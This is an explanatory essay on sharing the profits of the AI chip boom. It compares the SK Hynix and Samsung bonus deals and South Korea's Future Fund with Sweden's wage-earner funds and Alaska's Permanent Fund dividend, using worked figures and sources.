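In 2025 SK Hynix agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool each year for ten years and to pay the bonuses in cash. The company held back a fifth of each employee's first bonus under the agreement, for 2025, to pay later. That fifth was 592.8% of monthly base pay (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 임단협 3주 만에 가결…PS 세금 보전·이연금 일시지급*), so the full bonus was nearly 30 times monthly base pay.

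The 2026 bonus should be much larger. Cho and Song (2026), in *SK Hanik, with '700 Million Performance Bonuses,' Agrees to Pay 60%*, give the securities industry's forecast of 250 trillion won in operating profit for the year:

- The bonus pool would be 25 trillion won, or about $18 billion.
- Divided among about 35,000 domestic employees, it comes to about 710 million won each before tax, or $520,000.
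- Divided among South Korea's roughly 52 million residents, it comes to about 480,000 won each, or $350.

If SK Hynix's entire operating profit were divided equally among South Korea's residents, each would receive only 4.8 million won. A share of profit that makes the company's employees rich would give each citizen little, because SK Hynix employs fewer than one resident in a thousand.

In August 2026, SK Hynix management and union negotiators agreed to pay 60% of the bonus in company shares. The company said this would tie employees' interests to its long-term growth. The production workers' unions rejected the deal by 7,535 to 7,510. Three weeks later they accepted a revised version by 8,731 to 6,566.

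| Part of the bonus | Rejected in August | Accepted in September | Average amount under the September deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40% | 50% | 355 million won |
| Shares in the same year | 40% | 30% | 213 million won |
| Shares over the next two years | 20% | 20% | 142 million won |

The September deal also requires the company to make up any loss in the shares' value by the close of the first day employees can sell them. The company pays this in cash and covers the tax on the payment. After that day employees bear the risk, so a cautious employee would sell at once.

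The first bonuses on the new terms are due in 2027. SK Hynix also agreed to pay the rest of the 2025 bonus early, with interest at 4.5% a year. In years when it makes a loss, the company may defer up to 3% of wages. Mondragon's members take a much larger risk, since a loss permanently reduces their capital accounts.

### Samsung: a deal under threat of a strike

Samsung's union had told its members that SK Hynix's bonuses for the previous year were more than three times theirs. After months of negotiations, a strike threat and government mediation, nearly 74% of those voting approved a deal on 27 May (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). The deal created a ten-year bonus scheme for semiconductor workers, and for 2026 the company will pay them 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit. About 78,000 employees could get roughly $370,000 each, or $29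 billion in total, depending on profit for the whole year.

These 78,000 people make up just over 60% of Samsung's workforce. Workers in other divisions, such as the one that makes phones and televisions, don't share in the chip bonus. A smaller union representing consumer electronics workers asked a court to block the agreement. In August the Donghaeng Union, which mainly represents that division, demanded 1,000 Samsung shares for each employee and announced a rally outside the company's offices in Seoul.

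The larger union, whose members mostly work in chips, refused to bargain jointly with Donghaeng, the smaller union, for 2027 and told it to apply for separate negotiations if it wanted its demands fully represented. A profit share can be limited to the most profitable division, whereas an ESOP would normally have included both groups because its shares are in the whole company.

Both agreements cover only the companies' own employees, so subcontractors' workers get nothing from them. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, responded to the bonuses by proposing a "social solidarity wage" that would spread the gains more widely, according to The Asia Business Daily's *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?*. Moon Geum-joo, a lawmaker who chairs the ruling party's committee on farming and fishing, argued in April that rural communities should also get some of the proceeds, because they had borne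 the losses from the free trade agreements that opened foreign markets to chipmakers.

### The "national dividend"

On 11 May, while Samsung's dispute was unresolved, President Lee Jae Myung's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed a "national dividend" on Facebook. He argued that chipmakers owe their AI profits to industries that the whole country had spent 50 years building, so every citizen should get some of the money back. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reports that he cited Norway's investment of its oil revenue as a model.

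Kim Yong-beom's argument is a better case for paying everybody than for paying particular groups. If half a century of shared effort creates a claim, then farmers, subcontractors' employees and retired teachers all have one, and nobody could work out what each contributed. But "dividend" was a loose term for his proposal, because many citizens would have received no cash from the possible uses listed in AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*: pensions, basic income in rural areas, training, and support for artists and young people's startups.

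The South Korean stock market then fell more than 5% in a single day. Samsung and SK Hynix shares recovered some of their losses after the president's office said the post was a personal opinion unrelated to any internal discussion. The recovery suggests the proposal had worried investors, but it was probably not the only cause of the fall, since Samsung's workers were threatening to strike at the time.

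Kim Yong-beom may have added to the alarm by referring to both "excess profits" and "excess tax revenue". A new levy on profits would take money from shareholders, but spending tax the companies already owe would not. Park Su-young, an opposition lawmaker, called the idea socialist and asked where companies would find the money to invest if they gave their profits to unions and the public. This is a reasonable objection to a levy or very large bonuses, but not to spending existing tax revenue. Park also pointed out that chip booms end, which is a problem for any permanent dividend.

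### The Future Fund

By June, ministers were proposing different uses for the money. The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, wanted a sovereign wealth fund to save for future generations, while the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, thought companies should above all reinvest their profits. In July President Lee committed to a "future response fund", according to The Korea Times' *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue* (2026). The National Assembly passed the law creating the fund on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions, according to 이데일리's *미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026).

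The Future Fund should start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won, or about $152 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). Most of this is tax revenue above its long-term trend. In August, the government proposed setting a benchmark from the average growth of national tax revenue over the past decade and putting any forecast revenue above it into the fund (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*).

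If the benchmark is 420 trillion won and the government expects to collect 560 trillion, the fund gets the 140 trillion difference. If the benchmark rises to 440 trillion the following year and revenue drops to 410 trillion, the government can withdraw 30 trillion for its ordinary budget.

The plan for 2027 allocates about 39 trillion won to spending programmes, as 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, reports:

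| Use | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| New growth industries | 13.7 |
| Regional development | 9.8 |
| Education and talent | 9.0 |
| Young people | 6.4 |

Another 129.2 trillion won is a reserve for future investment and for years when tax revenue falls. None of the money is set aside for a citizen dividend. The law also does not transfer any of the chipmakers' shares to the fund, so the public gains no new claim on their profits beyond the tax the companies pay. The fund is closer to a rainy-day fund with a large investment budget than to a public wealth fund.

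The reserve could support only a very small permanent dividend. If it earned 4% a year after inflation and the government paid out all of that, each resident would receive about 100,000 won a year, or $73. Paying much more would take many more years of deposits, but the Assembly's budget office expects above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028 and none in 2029 or 2030.

A parliamentary committee review warned in the autumn that the fund's revenue was unstable and that the government would have too much discretion over it (권, 2026, *미래대응기금 세수 변동성 취약… 국회 재정통제성도 약화 가능성*). Lawmakers then lowered the limit on how much ministers can change each main spending item without a vote, from 30% to 20%. They also allowed the government to use the reserve to repay national debt, which could be a sensible use of a windfall but would leave less to invest.

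A national dividend is still possible. On 30 November the ruling party's leader, Kim Min-seok, suggested using excess tax revenue for a national dividend or "K-Bonus" while household incomes are falling. It was too late to add one to the 2027 budget. According to *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026), the party's policy chief has since said that lawmakers could consider it in a supplementary budget, but a fiscal researcher objected that the government's freedom to adjust the Future Fund's spending would not cover a new nationwide payment. A one-off payment of 500,000 won to every resident would cost 26 trillion won, slightly more than SK Hynix's forecast bonus pool.

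Taiwan's government has gone further and plans to pay everyone NT$10,000 (roughly $300) as an "AI dividend", the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *賴清德推AI紅利 全民共享普發1萬！「這國家」5月即拋類似分紅藍圖*.

### The power to stop production

Chip workers got their share because they could stop production when customers urgently needed chips. SK Hynix makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI processors, and is forecast to make almost 700 billion won in profit a day. If a strike shut down all its plants for five weeks and the company never recovered the lost sales, it would cost about as much profit as the entire annual bonus pool. A real strike might stop only part of production, but it could also drive customers to rivals. At Samsung, the government also wanted a settlement because a long stoppage could have hurt the whole economy.

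Citizens have no similar way to put pressure on the companies. They can vote, but a general election covers many issues, and a payment of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to decide one. Still, the public may well gain more than the workers in total. The government expects 158.5 trillion won of above-trend tax revenue in 2027, more than twice the roughly 65 trillion won that the two bonus schemes would pay for 2026. But the workers' agreements specify their percentage, while parliament decides each year what citizens get from the tax.

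If automation meant SK Hynix needed only 3,500 employees, the same pool would pay each of them 7.1 billion won, and the other 31,500 would get nothing. At first, those who stayed might have even more bargaining power, because each would be harder to replace. But if managers and machines could keep the plants running without them, a strike would no longer be much of a threat.

The agreement offers some protection against this, because the size of the pool doesn't depend on how many people the company employs, and the scheme is supposed to run until 2034. But *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's management revised the terms a year after promising ten years of cash bonuses. The unions could reject the first revision and win better terms because the company still needed their members at work. A union at a nearly empty plant would probably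 have to accept a worse offer.

A fixed pool also gives employees a reason to oppose hiring, much as in Ward's model of a cooperative. If SK Hynix hired another 3,500 people and its profit stayed the same, the average bonus would fall by about 65 million won. Unlike a cooperative's members, the employees don't control hiring.

They have gained little control over anything else either. The reported terms include no board seats and no say over investment or automation. The shares will carry votes once employees own them, but half of a 25-trillion-won pool is about $9 billion, less than 1% of a company worth $1 trillion. Employees could build a larger stake if they kept their shares year after year, but many will probably sell.

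Some SK Hynix employees formed a new union to protest the switch from cash to shares. Individual shareholders have sued the chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, arguing that bonuses linked to operating profit need shareholders' approval. The case raises the question of whether a profit share is pay, which managers can negotiate, or a distribution of profit, which belongs to the owners. If the shareholders win, the employees' 10% could depend on a shareholder vote, and shareholders would be better off rejecting it.

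## Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish unions spent decades limiting their pay claims at the most productive firms, whereas South Korea's chip workers used a boom to claim as much of their employers' profit as they could. From the 1950s LO, Sweden's main trade union confederation, bargained nationally for equal pay for similar work, whatever each employer could afford. This "solidarity" policy raised the lowest wages and drove weak firms out of business, and the government helped their workers move to stronger ones. But the most productive firms paid less than they could have, and their shareholders kept the difference.

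Suppose an exporter and a textile mill each employ 1,000 people. After other costs and a normal return to shareholders, the exporter could pay each worker 60,000 kronor a year and the mill 50,000. If the national wage is 50,000, the exporter makes an extra 10 million kronor a year. If its workers demand that money, they reopen the pay gap that the policy is meant to close. If they don't ask for it, the exporter's owners keep it and the mill's workers gain nothing.

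Metalworkers raised the problem at LO's 1971 congress, and LO asked the economist Rudolf Meidner, who had helped to design the wage policy, to solve it. Meidner (1978) set out three aims in *Employee Investment Funds*: to support the wage policy, to stop wealth from concentrating among the owners of companies that fund their growth from their own profits, and to give employees more influence over the economy. The solution also had to avoid new pay gaps between workers. That ruled out a profit share like SK Hynix's, which would have given the exporter's staff a bonus and the mill's staff nothing.

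The extra profits were probably smaller than the theory implied. Westerberg (2022) explains in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* that successful firms competed for scarce workers by paying above the national rate, which reduced those profits.

### Twenty per cent of profit, in new shares

Meidner and a younger colleague, Anna Hedborg, took the basic idea from German union economists, who had been proposing since 1957 that companies hand part of their profits to workers' funds. Many of the German plans gave workers individual stakes that they could eventually sell. *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (Ikebe, 2022), a dissertation based on union and party archives, quotes Meidner's memory of rejecting individual stakes on a research trip in 1974. From their train at Heidelberg station, he and Hedborg saw an advertisement in which a beaming worker received a share certificate from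 a banker. Hedborg asked whether he wanted that, and he said no.

LO's congress adopted their plan in June 1976. Every year, each company above a certain size would issue new shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profit and give them to union-run funds. Meidner suggested a threshold of between 50 and 100 employees, but the congress changed this to "as low as possible". In 1972 fewer than 2% of Swedish firms had 50 or more employees, but those firms employed two-thirds of the workers.

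If a company has a million shares worth 100 kronor each and makes a profit of 10 million kronor, or 10% of its value, it owes the funds 2 million kronor. It issues 20,000 new shares to them and keeps the cash. The old owners now hold 1,000,000 of 1,020,000 shares, or about 98%. If the same thing happens every year, their stake after *t* years is 1/1.02^*t*, which falls to one half after 35 years. If yearly profit is a fraction *r* of the company's value, their stake is 1/(1 + 0.2*r*)^*t*.

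| Profit as a share of the company's value | Years until the funds own half, by this formula | Funds' share after 10 years, by LO's figures | Funds' share after 25 years, by LO's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 9% | 21% |
| 10% | 35 | 17% | 38% |
| 15% | 24 | 24% | 50% |
| 20% | 18 | 30% | 60% |

In LO's figures, which Ikebe reproduces, the transfer is slightly slower than under the formula. This would happen if companies added some of the year's profit to their assets before pricing the new shares. Either way, the funds would take over the most profitable companies first, which were the ones that gained most from wage restraint.

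At Volvo, the funds were expected to have working control in five years and a majority within twenty, according to OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question*. Under the formula, reaching a majority in twenty years requires a profit rate of nearly 18%, and at that rate the funds would own only about 16% of the shares after five years. "Working control" would therefore have meant being the largest shareholder among many small ones.

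Under the plan, the law would have to stop companies from giving the funds shares with weaker votes. At the telephone maker LM Ericsson, for example, 16% of the shareholders had 190 times as many votes as the other 84%. Local unions would cast the first 20% of the votes in each company. Any votes beyond that would go to funds organised by industry, with boards chosen mostly by unions. The funds could never sell their shares, and their dividends would pay for workers' education, research and culture.

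This was a stock levy, like the one in the 2026 US Senate bill. It would have cost existing owners about as much as a 20% tax on profits, but the money would have stayed in the business. The employee threshold was a weakness because a company that automated until it had 40 employees might have escaped the levy no matter how much it earned. LO discussed adding a threshold based on capital but did not settle on one.

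### Control and investment

Meidner argued that workers had helped pay for industry's growth by accepting lower wages, while existing shareholders owned all the gains. Parliament was already giving unions more say in management decisions, but he thought that "influence and control are not enough" without ownership. He wanted unions to hold the shares because he distrusted state ownership, which he associated with bureaucracy.

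Employers thought the plan would end private ownership of large companies, and by LO's own figures it could have. *Socialists at the Gate* (Westerberg, 2020) describes business leaders who felt this threat during an economic crisis. Unions would eventually have negotiated wages with company boards they had helped elect. At first, employers were open to some forms of profit sharing. In 1976 a group working for them proposed a voluntary scheme in which individual workers would own shares, with tax breaks for buying them.

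They also had a reasonable argument about investment. Ignoring tax, an investor in a project that earns 10% would keep only 8% after the levy. The project would have to earn 12.5% to give her 10%, so companies would find it harder to sell new shares to outsiders. Meidner accepted that share prices would fall, but expected investment to recover once prices had adjusted. He also acknowledged that owners might sell in a panic if parliament passed the plan amid bitter political conflict, which was surely the most likely way for it to pass.

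The levy would also have been difficult to apply to multinationals. It covered only profits made in Sweden, and a company could move those abroad on paper by changing the prices its subsidiaries charged each other. Meidner suggested that if a multinational reported suspiciously low Swedish profits, the authorities could estimate the true figure from its worldwide results.

### From new shares to bought shares

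The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power in September 1976 after 44 years. In February 1978 a joint working group of the party and LO proposed a weaker version of the plan, which applied only to companies with more than 500 employees and let parliament reset the 20% rate every five years. The party's leaders still rejected it, and Olof Palme, the former prime minister, told the party board that it had never decided to give wage-earners a majority in Swedish companies.

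Kjell-Olof Feldt, the party's leading economic spokesman, then led the work on a different plan. He thought Sweden invested too little and that workers would accept lower wages more readily if some of the resulting profit went into funds for them. His funds would buy shares with cash, so they could not dilute existing owners' stakes, and an owner who disliked the funds could refuse to sell.

The Social Democrats returned to power in 1982, and parliament passed the law in December 1983 by 164 votes to 158. During the debate, a press photographer took a picture of Feldt, by then finance minister, writing an obscene rhyme about the funds he was proposing.

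| | The 1976 plan | The 1983 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of shares | Companies issue new ones to the funds | Funds buy them at market prices |
| Financing | 20% of pre-tax profit, paid in shares | A 20% tax on profits above 500,000 kronor and a payroll charge of 0.2% |
| Limit on holdings | None | 8% of the votes in a listed company for each fund |
| End date | None | No new money after 1990 |
| Boards | Mostly chosen by unions | Nine members appointed by the government |
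| Local unions' votes | The first 20% of all votes in the company | Up to half of each fund's votes |

The law set up five regional funds within the public pension system. It required at least five of each fund's nine board members to come from unions, and the government appointed seven of the nine. They included factory workers, assistant nurses and engineers, and none had managed investments professionally, although the funds' chief executives came from banks and finance companies. Each fund was to receive 400 million kronor a year, or 14 billion kronor for all five over seven years.

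### Performance and use of votes

At the end of 1991 the funds were worth 20.1 billion kronor, of which 14.4 billion was in listed shares. Together they were the eighth-largest owner on the Stockholm exchange, with 2.6% of its value. Under the 1976 plan, seven years of share issues would have given the funds about 13% of a company that earned 10% a year.

The funds did slightly worse than the stock market. Sweden's national audit office found that they had performed 5% below the most comparable index, while the social insurance board put the gap at 1.5%. The law required them to pay a 3% real return to the rest of the pension system. They were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of this target at the end of 1989, but share prices then fell, and by the end of 1991 they were 2.3 billion short. *Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) concluded that the funds had generally met their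 financial objectives, probably because its figures, according to Westerberg, stop in 1989.

The funds' investments in unlisted companies went badly, though they were only about 4% of the total. Business groups discouraged private investors from working with the funds, which were rarely offered the best deals. The state valued the 52 unlisted holdings at 589 million kronor when it took them over, and sold them for 310.5 million. Some of that loss came from selling quickly during a recession, but the official in charge thought only five of the companies had real potential for growth.

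Each fund could hold at most 8% of a company's votes, and half of those were available to the local union, so the funds had little influence at shareholders' meetings. Five funds at the limit would together have held 40%, enough to control many listed firms, but they never combined their votes in this way. In 1990 one fund, a large investor in the clothing chain H&M, wanted to put an outside candidate on the company's board, but the majority owner refused. Meidner himself concluded that the funds hardly differed from ordinary investment companies.

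### Abolition

A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election, and its first bill abolished the funds. Ministers regarded them as an attempt to socialise business and wanted to spend the funds' money in a way that would prevent a later Social Democratic government from reviving the funds.

In 1992 the state paid 6.5 billion kronor into two new venture capital companies, Atle and Bure. Businesses that had paid the profits tax received shares in these companies or their regional funds. Research foundations got about 10 billion kronor in January 1994, and two universities got 1.7 billion to become private foundations. A rise in share prices then allowed the government to give research another 8 billion. The total came to about 27 billion kronor. The audit office estimated that reorganising the portfolio so quickly had cost 3 billion. Bure later invested heavily in private hospitals and privately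 run schools.

The government compensated the companies that had paid the tax but gave no shares or cash to the workers whose wage restraint was the original reason for the funds.

### Why it failed

On 4 October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched through Stockholm against the funds, in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. The employers' confederation had organised some 200 local committees, which recruited thousands of mostly small business owners. It had also arranged hundreds of buses, trains and flights to bring them there. Stockholm School of Economics' *Swedish business as a social movement?* summarises Westerberg's argument that this was a real social movement, although backed by a wealthy organisation. In 1982 alone, business groups spent an estimated 60 million kronor on the campaign, more than all the political parties together spent on that year's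 election.

The dates don't fit well with the view that employers defeated Meidner, though Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) blames "terrified elites". Ikebe, who openly favours the original plan, shows from party minutes that the leaders had serious objections to it before the first concerted business campaign began in April 1978. The compulsory share issues had been dropped from the proposal more than two years before the march. Still, one of Palme's two reasons for rejecting the 1978 version was electoral, so he may have been anticipating a fight that had barely started.

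The employers probably had more influence on the law that parliament passed. Between September 1981 and August 1982, the share of the public opposed to the funds rose from 38% to 57%, and the share in favour fell from 27% to 15%. But voters ranked the funds only sixth among the issues in the 1982 election, which the Social Democrats won. In the spring of 1983, Feldt added the limit on holdings and the end date.

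Union control was a weakness from the start. In polls on union-run funds, opponents outnumbered supporters by ten percentage points in 1976 and by 39 points by 1982. The sociologist Walter Korpi proposed letting every citizen vote for the funds' boards. Meidner and Hedborg objected that this would take control away from the people who did the work, while party leaders thought it looked too much like nationalisation. Many workers would have had little to do with the funds in any case. About 95% of the hotel and restaurant union's members, for example, worked in firms with fewer than 20 employees.

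The funds also offered no one a visible personal benefit. In 1981 Leif Blomberg, the new president of the metalworkers' union, demanded a direct link between the funds and each worker's wallet. LO could point to a survey in which 95% preferred to use the dividends collectively, but the 18,000 respondents were members taking part in a union study campaign and were probably keener than most.

Meidner had a good reason to refuse individual shares, because workers who sold them would have given up the votes that the plan was meant to win. But by 1991 the funds had little control over companies and paid nothing to individuals. Their assets came to about 2,300 kronor for each of Sweden's roughly 8.6 million residents, and a 3% return would have paid each person about 70 kronor a year. Alaskans get a yearly payment from their state's oil fund and would notice at once if a government abolished it,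 but few Swedes had a similar reason to object to the end of the wage-earner funds.

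## The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid an equal cash dividend every year since 1982 to almost everyone who lives there, including children. The money comes from a public wealth fund that the state built from oil revenue. State law includes a formula for the dividend, but the government began paying less than that amount in 2016. Many Alaskans objected, but the state has not paid the full amount since. In 2026 it paid $1,000, while the formula would have produced about $3,650.

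### Saving part of the oil money

In the 1970s Alaska's legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). Voters responded in 1976 with a constitutional amendment that requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income into a permanent fund. State law raises the share to 50% for leases after 1979 (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *Understanding the Fund*). The amendment doesn't cover taxes on oil companies, so the state can spend that money as it likes.

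The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), a state body with a board of trustees, invests the fund's money worldwide. About a third of the portfolio is in listed shares, and the rest is mostly in bonds, private companies and property. The first deposit, in 1977, was $734,000. Oil and mining royalties added $535 million in the year to June 2026, or 0.6% of the fund's value, so its growth now depends almost entirely on investment returns.

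The fund has two accounts, the principal and the earnings reserve. The principal holds the royalties and any other money that lawmakers have added to it, and the legislature can never spend it. The earnings reserve receives interest, rent, share dividends and profits on investments that APFC has sold, and lawmakers can spend it by a simple majority. At the end of June 2026 the principal was worth $73.8 billion and the earnings reserve $18.1 billion, for a total of $91.9 billion (APFC, 2026).

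Residents have no individual stake they could sell or leave to their children. A newcomer qualifies for the dividend after living in Alaska for a calendar year, and someone who moves away stops receiving it.

### Two payout rules

The original formula, set out in Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018), depends on the fund's realised income, which leaves out any rise in the value of investments it still owns. APFC reports $25.0 billion of such income over five recent years. With that figure, the formula works like this:

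1. Take 21% of the five-year total, which is slightly more than one average year's income. That gives $5.25 billion.
2. Set aside half of it, about $2.6 billion, for dividends.
3. Divide this among everyone who qualifies. With about 637,000 recipients, the number that the 2026 budget figures imply, each would get around $4,100, less some deductions for earlier obligations.

In 2018 the legislature added a second rule limiting how much the state can take from the fund for all purposes. The limit was 5.25% of the fund's average value at first and is now 5%. The average covers the first five of the previous six years, so lawmakers know the figure before they write the budget. The table shows the calculation for the budget year that began in July 2026, using values from APFC's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

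| | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Fund value, June 2021 | 81.5 |
| June 2022 | 75.9 |
| June 2023 | 77.6 |
| June 2024 | 80.0 |
| June 2025 | 84.7 |
| Five-year average | 79.9 |
| 5% of the average | 4.0 |

The 2018 rule makes the state's income from the fund much steadier, because the amount doesn't depend on when managers sell investments. But the rule doesn't set how the money is divided between residents and the government, and the legislature never repealed the old dividend formula. A $1,000 dividend costs $674 million, or 17% of the $4.0 billion. A dividend under the old formula would have cost about $2.4 billion, or 59%.

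If the whole $4.0 billion went to residents, each recipient would get about $6,300 a year. The fund holds about $144,000 per recipient. Replacing a $50,000 wage at the same payout rate would require $1 million per person.

### Returns

The fund earned 12.42% in the year to June 2026, well above its target of 8.54% but slightly below its benchmark portfolio's 12.90%, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). By the end of July the fund's value had dropped to $87.9 billion, as APFC's *Committed to Alaskans* shows, mostly because the state had taken its $4.0 billion for the year.

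Over the 42 years to December 2025, the fund returned 8.8% a year, about six percentage points above inflation, so a 5% draw looks affordable in the long run. That draw would have been too large in the last five of those years, when inflation was unusually high and the fund returned 7.9% a year against a target of 9.5%.

The fund has missed part of the AI boom. In the three years to December 2025 it earned 9.6% a year, compared with 13.8% for a simple index portfolio. Its chief investment officer, Marcus Frampton, attributes the recent shortfall mainly to holding less than the benchmark in "expensive software and technology stocks". That caution could help the fund if those stocks fall, but a public fund can pass on the profits of AI companies only to the extent that it owns them.

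### Effects on work

Jones and Marinescu tested whether the dividend makes people work less. Almost everyone in Alaska receives it, so they couldn't compare recipients with other Alaskans. Instead, they used the synthetic control method to compare Alaska with a weighted mix of other states. They chose the mix that best matched Alaska's employment, industries, age groups and education before 1982, and treated any later difference as the effect of the dividend. To see how easily chance could produce such a difference, they repeated the procedure for the other states and for other starting years.

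The study found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, which was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison mix of other states. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%. This could mean that some full-time workers cut their hours, or that people who would otherwise have stayed at home took part-time jobs.

Research on lottery winners implies that extra income on this scale should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think the dividend also created jobs because people spent it locally. Earlier estimates suggest this spending would add about 1.0 percentage point, which still leaves a small net fall. Jones and Marinescu also found indirect support for their explanation, with almost no effect in businesses that serve local customers and signs of people working less in industries that sell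 outside the state.

This is good evidence that a modest dividend doesn't lead many people to quit their jobs, but weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on, since the average family received about $3,900 a year. Alaska also went through an oil boom and a crash in the 1980s, which no mix of other states could fully reproduce. And much of the fund's income comes from companies elsewhere, so the dividend brings new spending into Alaska. A national AI dividend would take more of its money from shareholders in the same country, who would then have less to spend.

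In a 2017 survey of Alaskans that Jones and Marinescu cite, 55% said the dividend had no effect on people's incentive or willingness to work, 21% said it had a positive effect and 16% a negative one. Two-fifths said the money had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives.

### What an equal payment does for low earners

An equal payment makes the most difference to people with the lowest incomes. Each child also receives one, so a single parent with two children received $3,600 in October 2026, including a $200 energy payment that the state added to each dividend.

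If one family of four earns $40,000 a year and another earns $400,000, the second has ten times the income of the first. A dividend of $1,000 per person reduces that ratio to 9.2, and a dividend of $3,650 reduces it to 7.6.

The dividend also gives ordinary families a kind of income that usually goes to the rich. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, cites federal survey data showing that in 2024 the top fifth of American households by income averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income, while the middle fifth averaged $1,300. A family of four gets $4,000 from a dividend of $1,000 per person. It would get $14,600 under the full formula, more than the average for the top fifth.

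Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, argues that cutting them to pay for government hurts low and middle earners most. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and a dividend cut works much like a tax of the same amount on every resident. This supports his argument, because the same amount is a larger share of a lower income.

The table compares the cut from $3,650 to $1,000 with a flat income tax that raises the same money. At an assumed average income of $50,000 per recipient, the tax rate would be 5.3%.

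| Income of a family of four | Loss from the dividend cut | Loss as a share of income | Cost of the income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,600 | 27% | $2,120 |
| $100,000 | $10,600 | 11% | $5,300 |
| $200,000 | $10,600 | 5% | $10,600 |
| $400,000 | $10,600 | 3% | $21,200 |

In this example, every family of four with less than $200,000 would have been better off with the tax. An income tax could also have applied to people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere and get no dividend. But unlike a dividend cut, it would have reduced what people keep from each extra dollar they earn, and the state would have needed to set up a system to collect it.

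### How the dividend lost its formula

For more than three decades the state could pay for services out of its oil income and leave the fund's earnings largely for dividends. Then oil prices fell. In 2015 the state had a deficit of about $3.5 billion and still paid a dividend of $2,072, the highest until then. A simple majority of lawmakers could have used the fund's earnings for the budget, but the Juneau Empire's *Most Alaskans to get nearly $2,072 each in oil money* warned that proposing this could be "the political kiss of death".

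In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and each resident got $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. Because the formula is in an ordinary law and not in the constitution, the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, and it can approve less than the formula provides.

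The next year lawmakers began using the fund to pay for services. The yearly draw now supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, which is the money that lawmakers are free to allocate. The dividend has therefore become part of the annual argument over the budget:

- In 2022 the Senate approved a payment of $5,500 per person. The House refused, and negotiators agreed on $3,850. Part of that depended on taking money from the state's main savings account, and the House fell one vote short of the required majority, according to Peninsula Clarion's *After House balks at bigger figure budget OK’d with $3,200 payout*. Residents got about $3,200, including an energy payment.
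- In 2025 the governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed about $3,900 and the legislature settled on $1,000, as Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD; vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025) reports. After inflation, this was the smallest dividend ever.
- In 2026 Dunleavy proposed the full formula amount, the House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000. They agreed on $1,000 plus the $200 energy payment.

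Voting rules favour a smaller dividend. The legislature can pass a balanced budget by a simple majority, but it needs a three-quarters vote in each chamber to draw on its main savings account. Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that the 2026 deal left a surplus of only $40 million, so a much larger dividend would have required the three-quarters vote. The state could also raise taxes to pay for a larger dividend, but cutting the dividend has been easier.

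The change has also made the dividend depend on oil again. Under the formula, it depended on world financial markets, and a bad year for Alaska's oil industry made little difference. Now it depends on how much the state can spare from the rest of its budget. Lawmakers could afford the $200 energy payment in 2026 because war with Iran had pushed up oil prices.

### Does a dividend protect the fund?

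Supporters of dividends argue that people will defend a fund that pays them personally. Alaska's early history fits this view. Politicians avoided spending the fund's earnings on services for decades, even during a severe deficit, and the state paid out $24.4 billion in dividends before that changed. Some politicians still speak of the dividend as residents' property, including one lawmaker who voted for the full amount in 2026 and called it "the people's money", according to the Juneau Independent. By contrast, Sweden's wage-earner funds, which paid individuals nothing, lasted only eight years.

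But Alaska's constitution also protects the principal, so popularity is not the only reason the fund has survived. Norway's oil fund has survived too, though it pays into the national budget and makes no direct payments to individuals.

Critics argue that dividends use up money that services need, and state budget figures support them. *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, an analysis by the legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Finance Division, puts the cost of a full dividend at $2.4 billion, compared with $1.3 billion of unrestricted state money for schools. It also says that state spending on buildings and other infrastructure is probably too low to maintain current services. Dunleavy's proposed budget would have more than tripled spending on dividends while keeping spending on state agencies flat.

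Since 2016, services have crowded out dividends far more than the reverse. A $1,000 dividend leaves 83% of the yearly draw for everything else. Alaska could have afforded more of both if it had kept an income tax, so the two compete partly because the state chose not to tax income.

Dividends seem to give people a stronger reason to defend this year's payment than the fund's savings. Dunleavy's 2026 proposal would have created a $1.5 billion deficit and used more than half of the state's main savings account. The Legislative Finance Division projected that if the state kept paying the full formula dividend without raising taxes or cutting other spending, it would empty that account by the 2028 budget year. If lawmakers then covered the deficits from the fund's earnings reserve, by 2033 the reserve would no longer be able to cover them.

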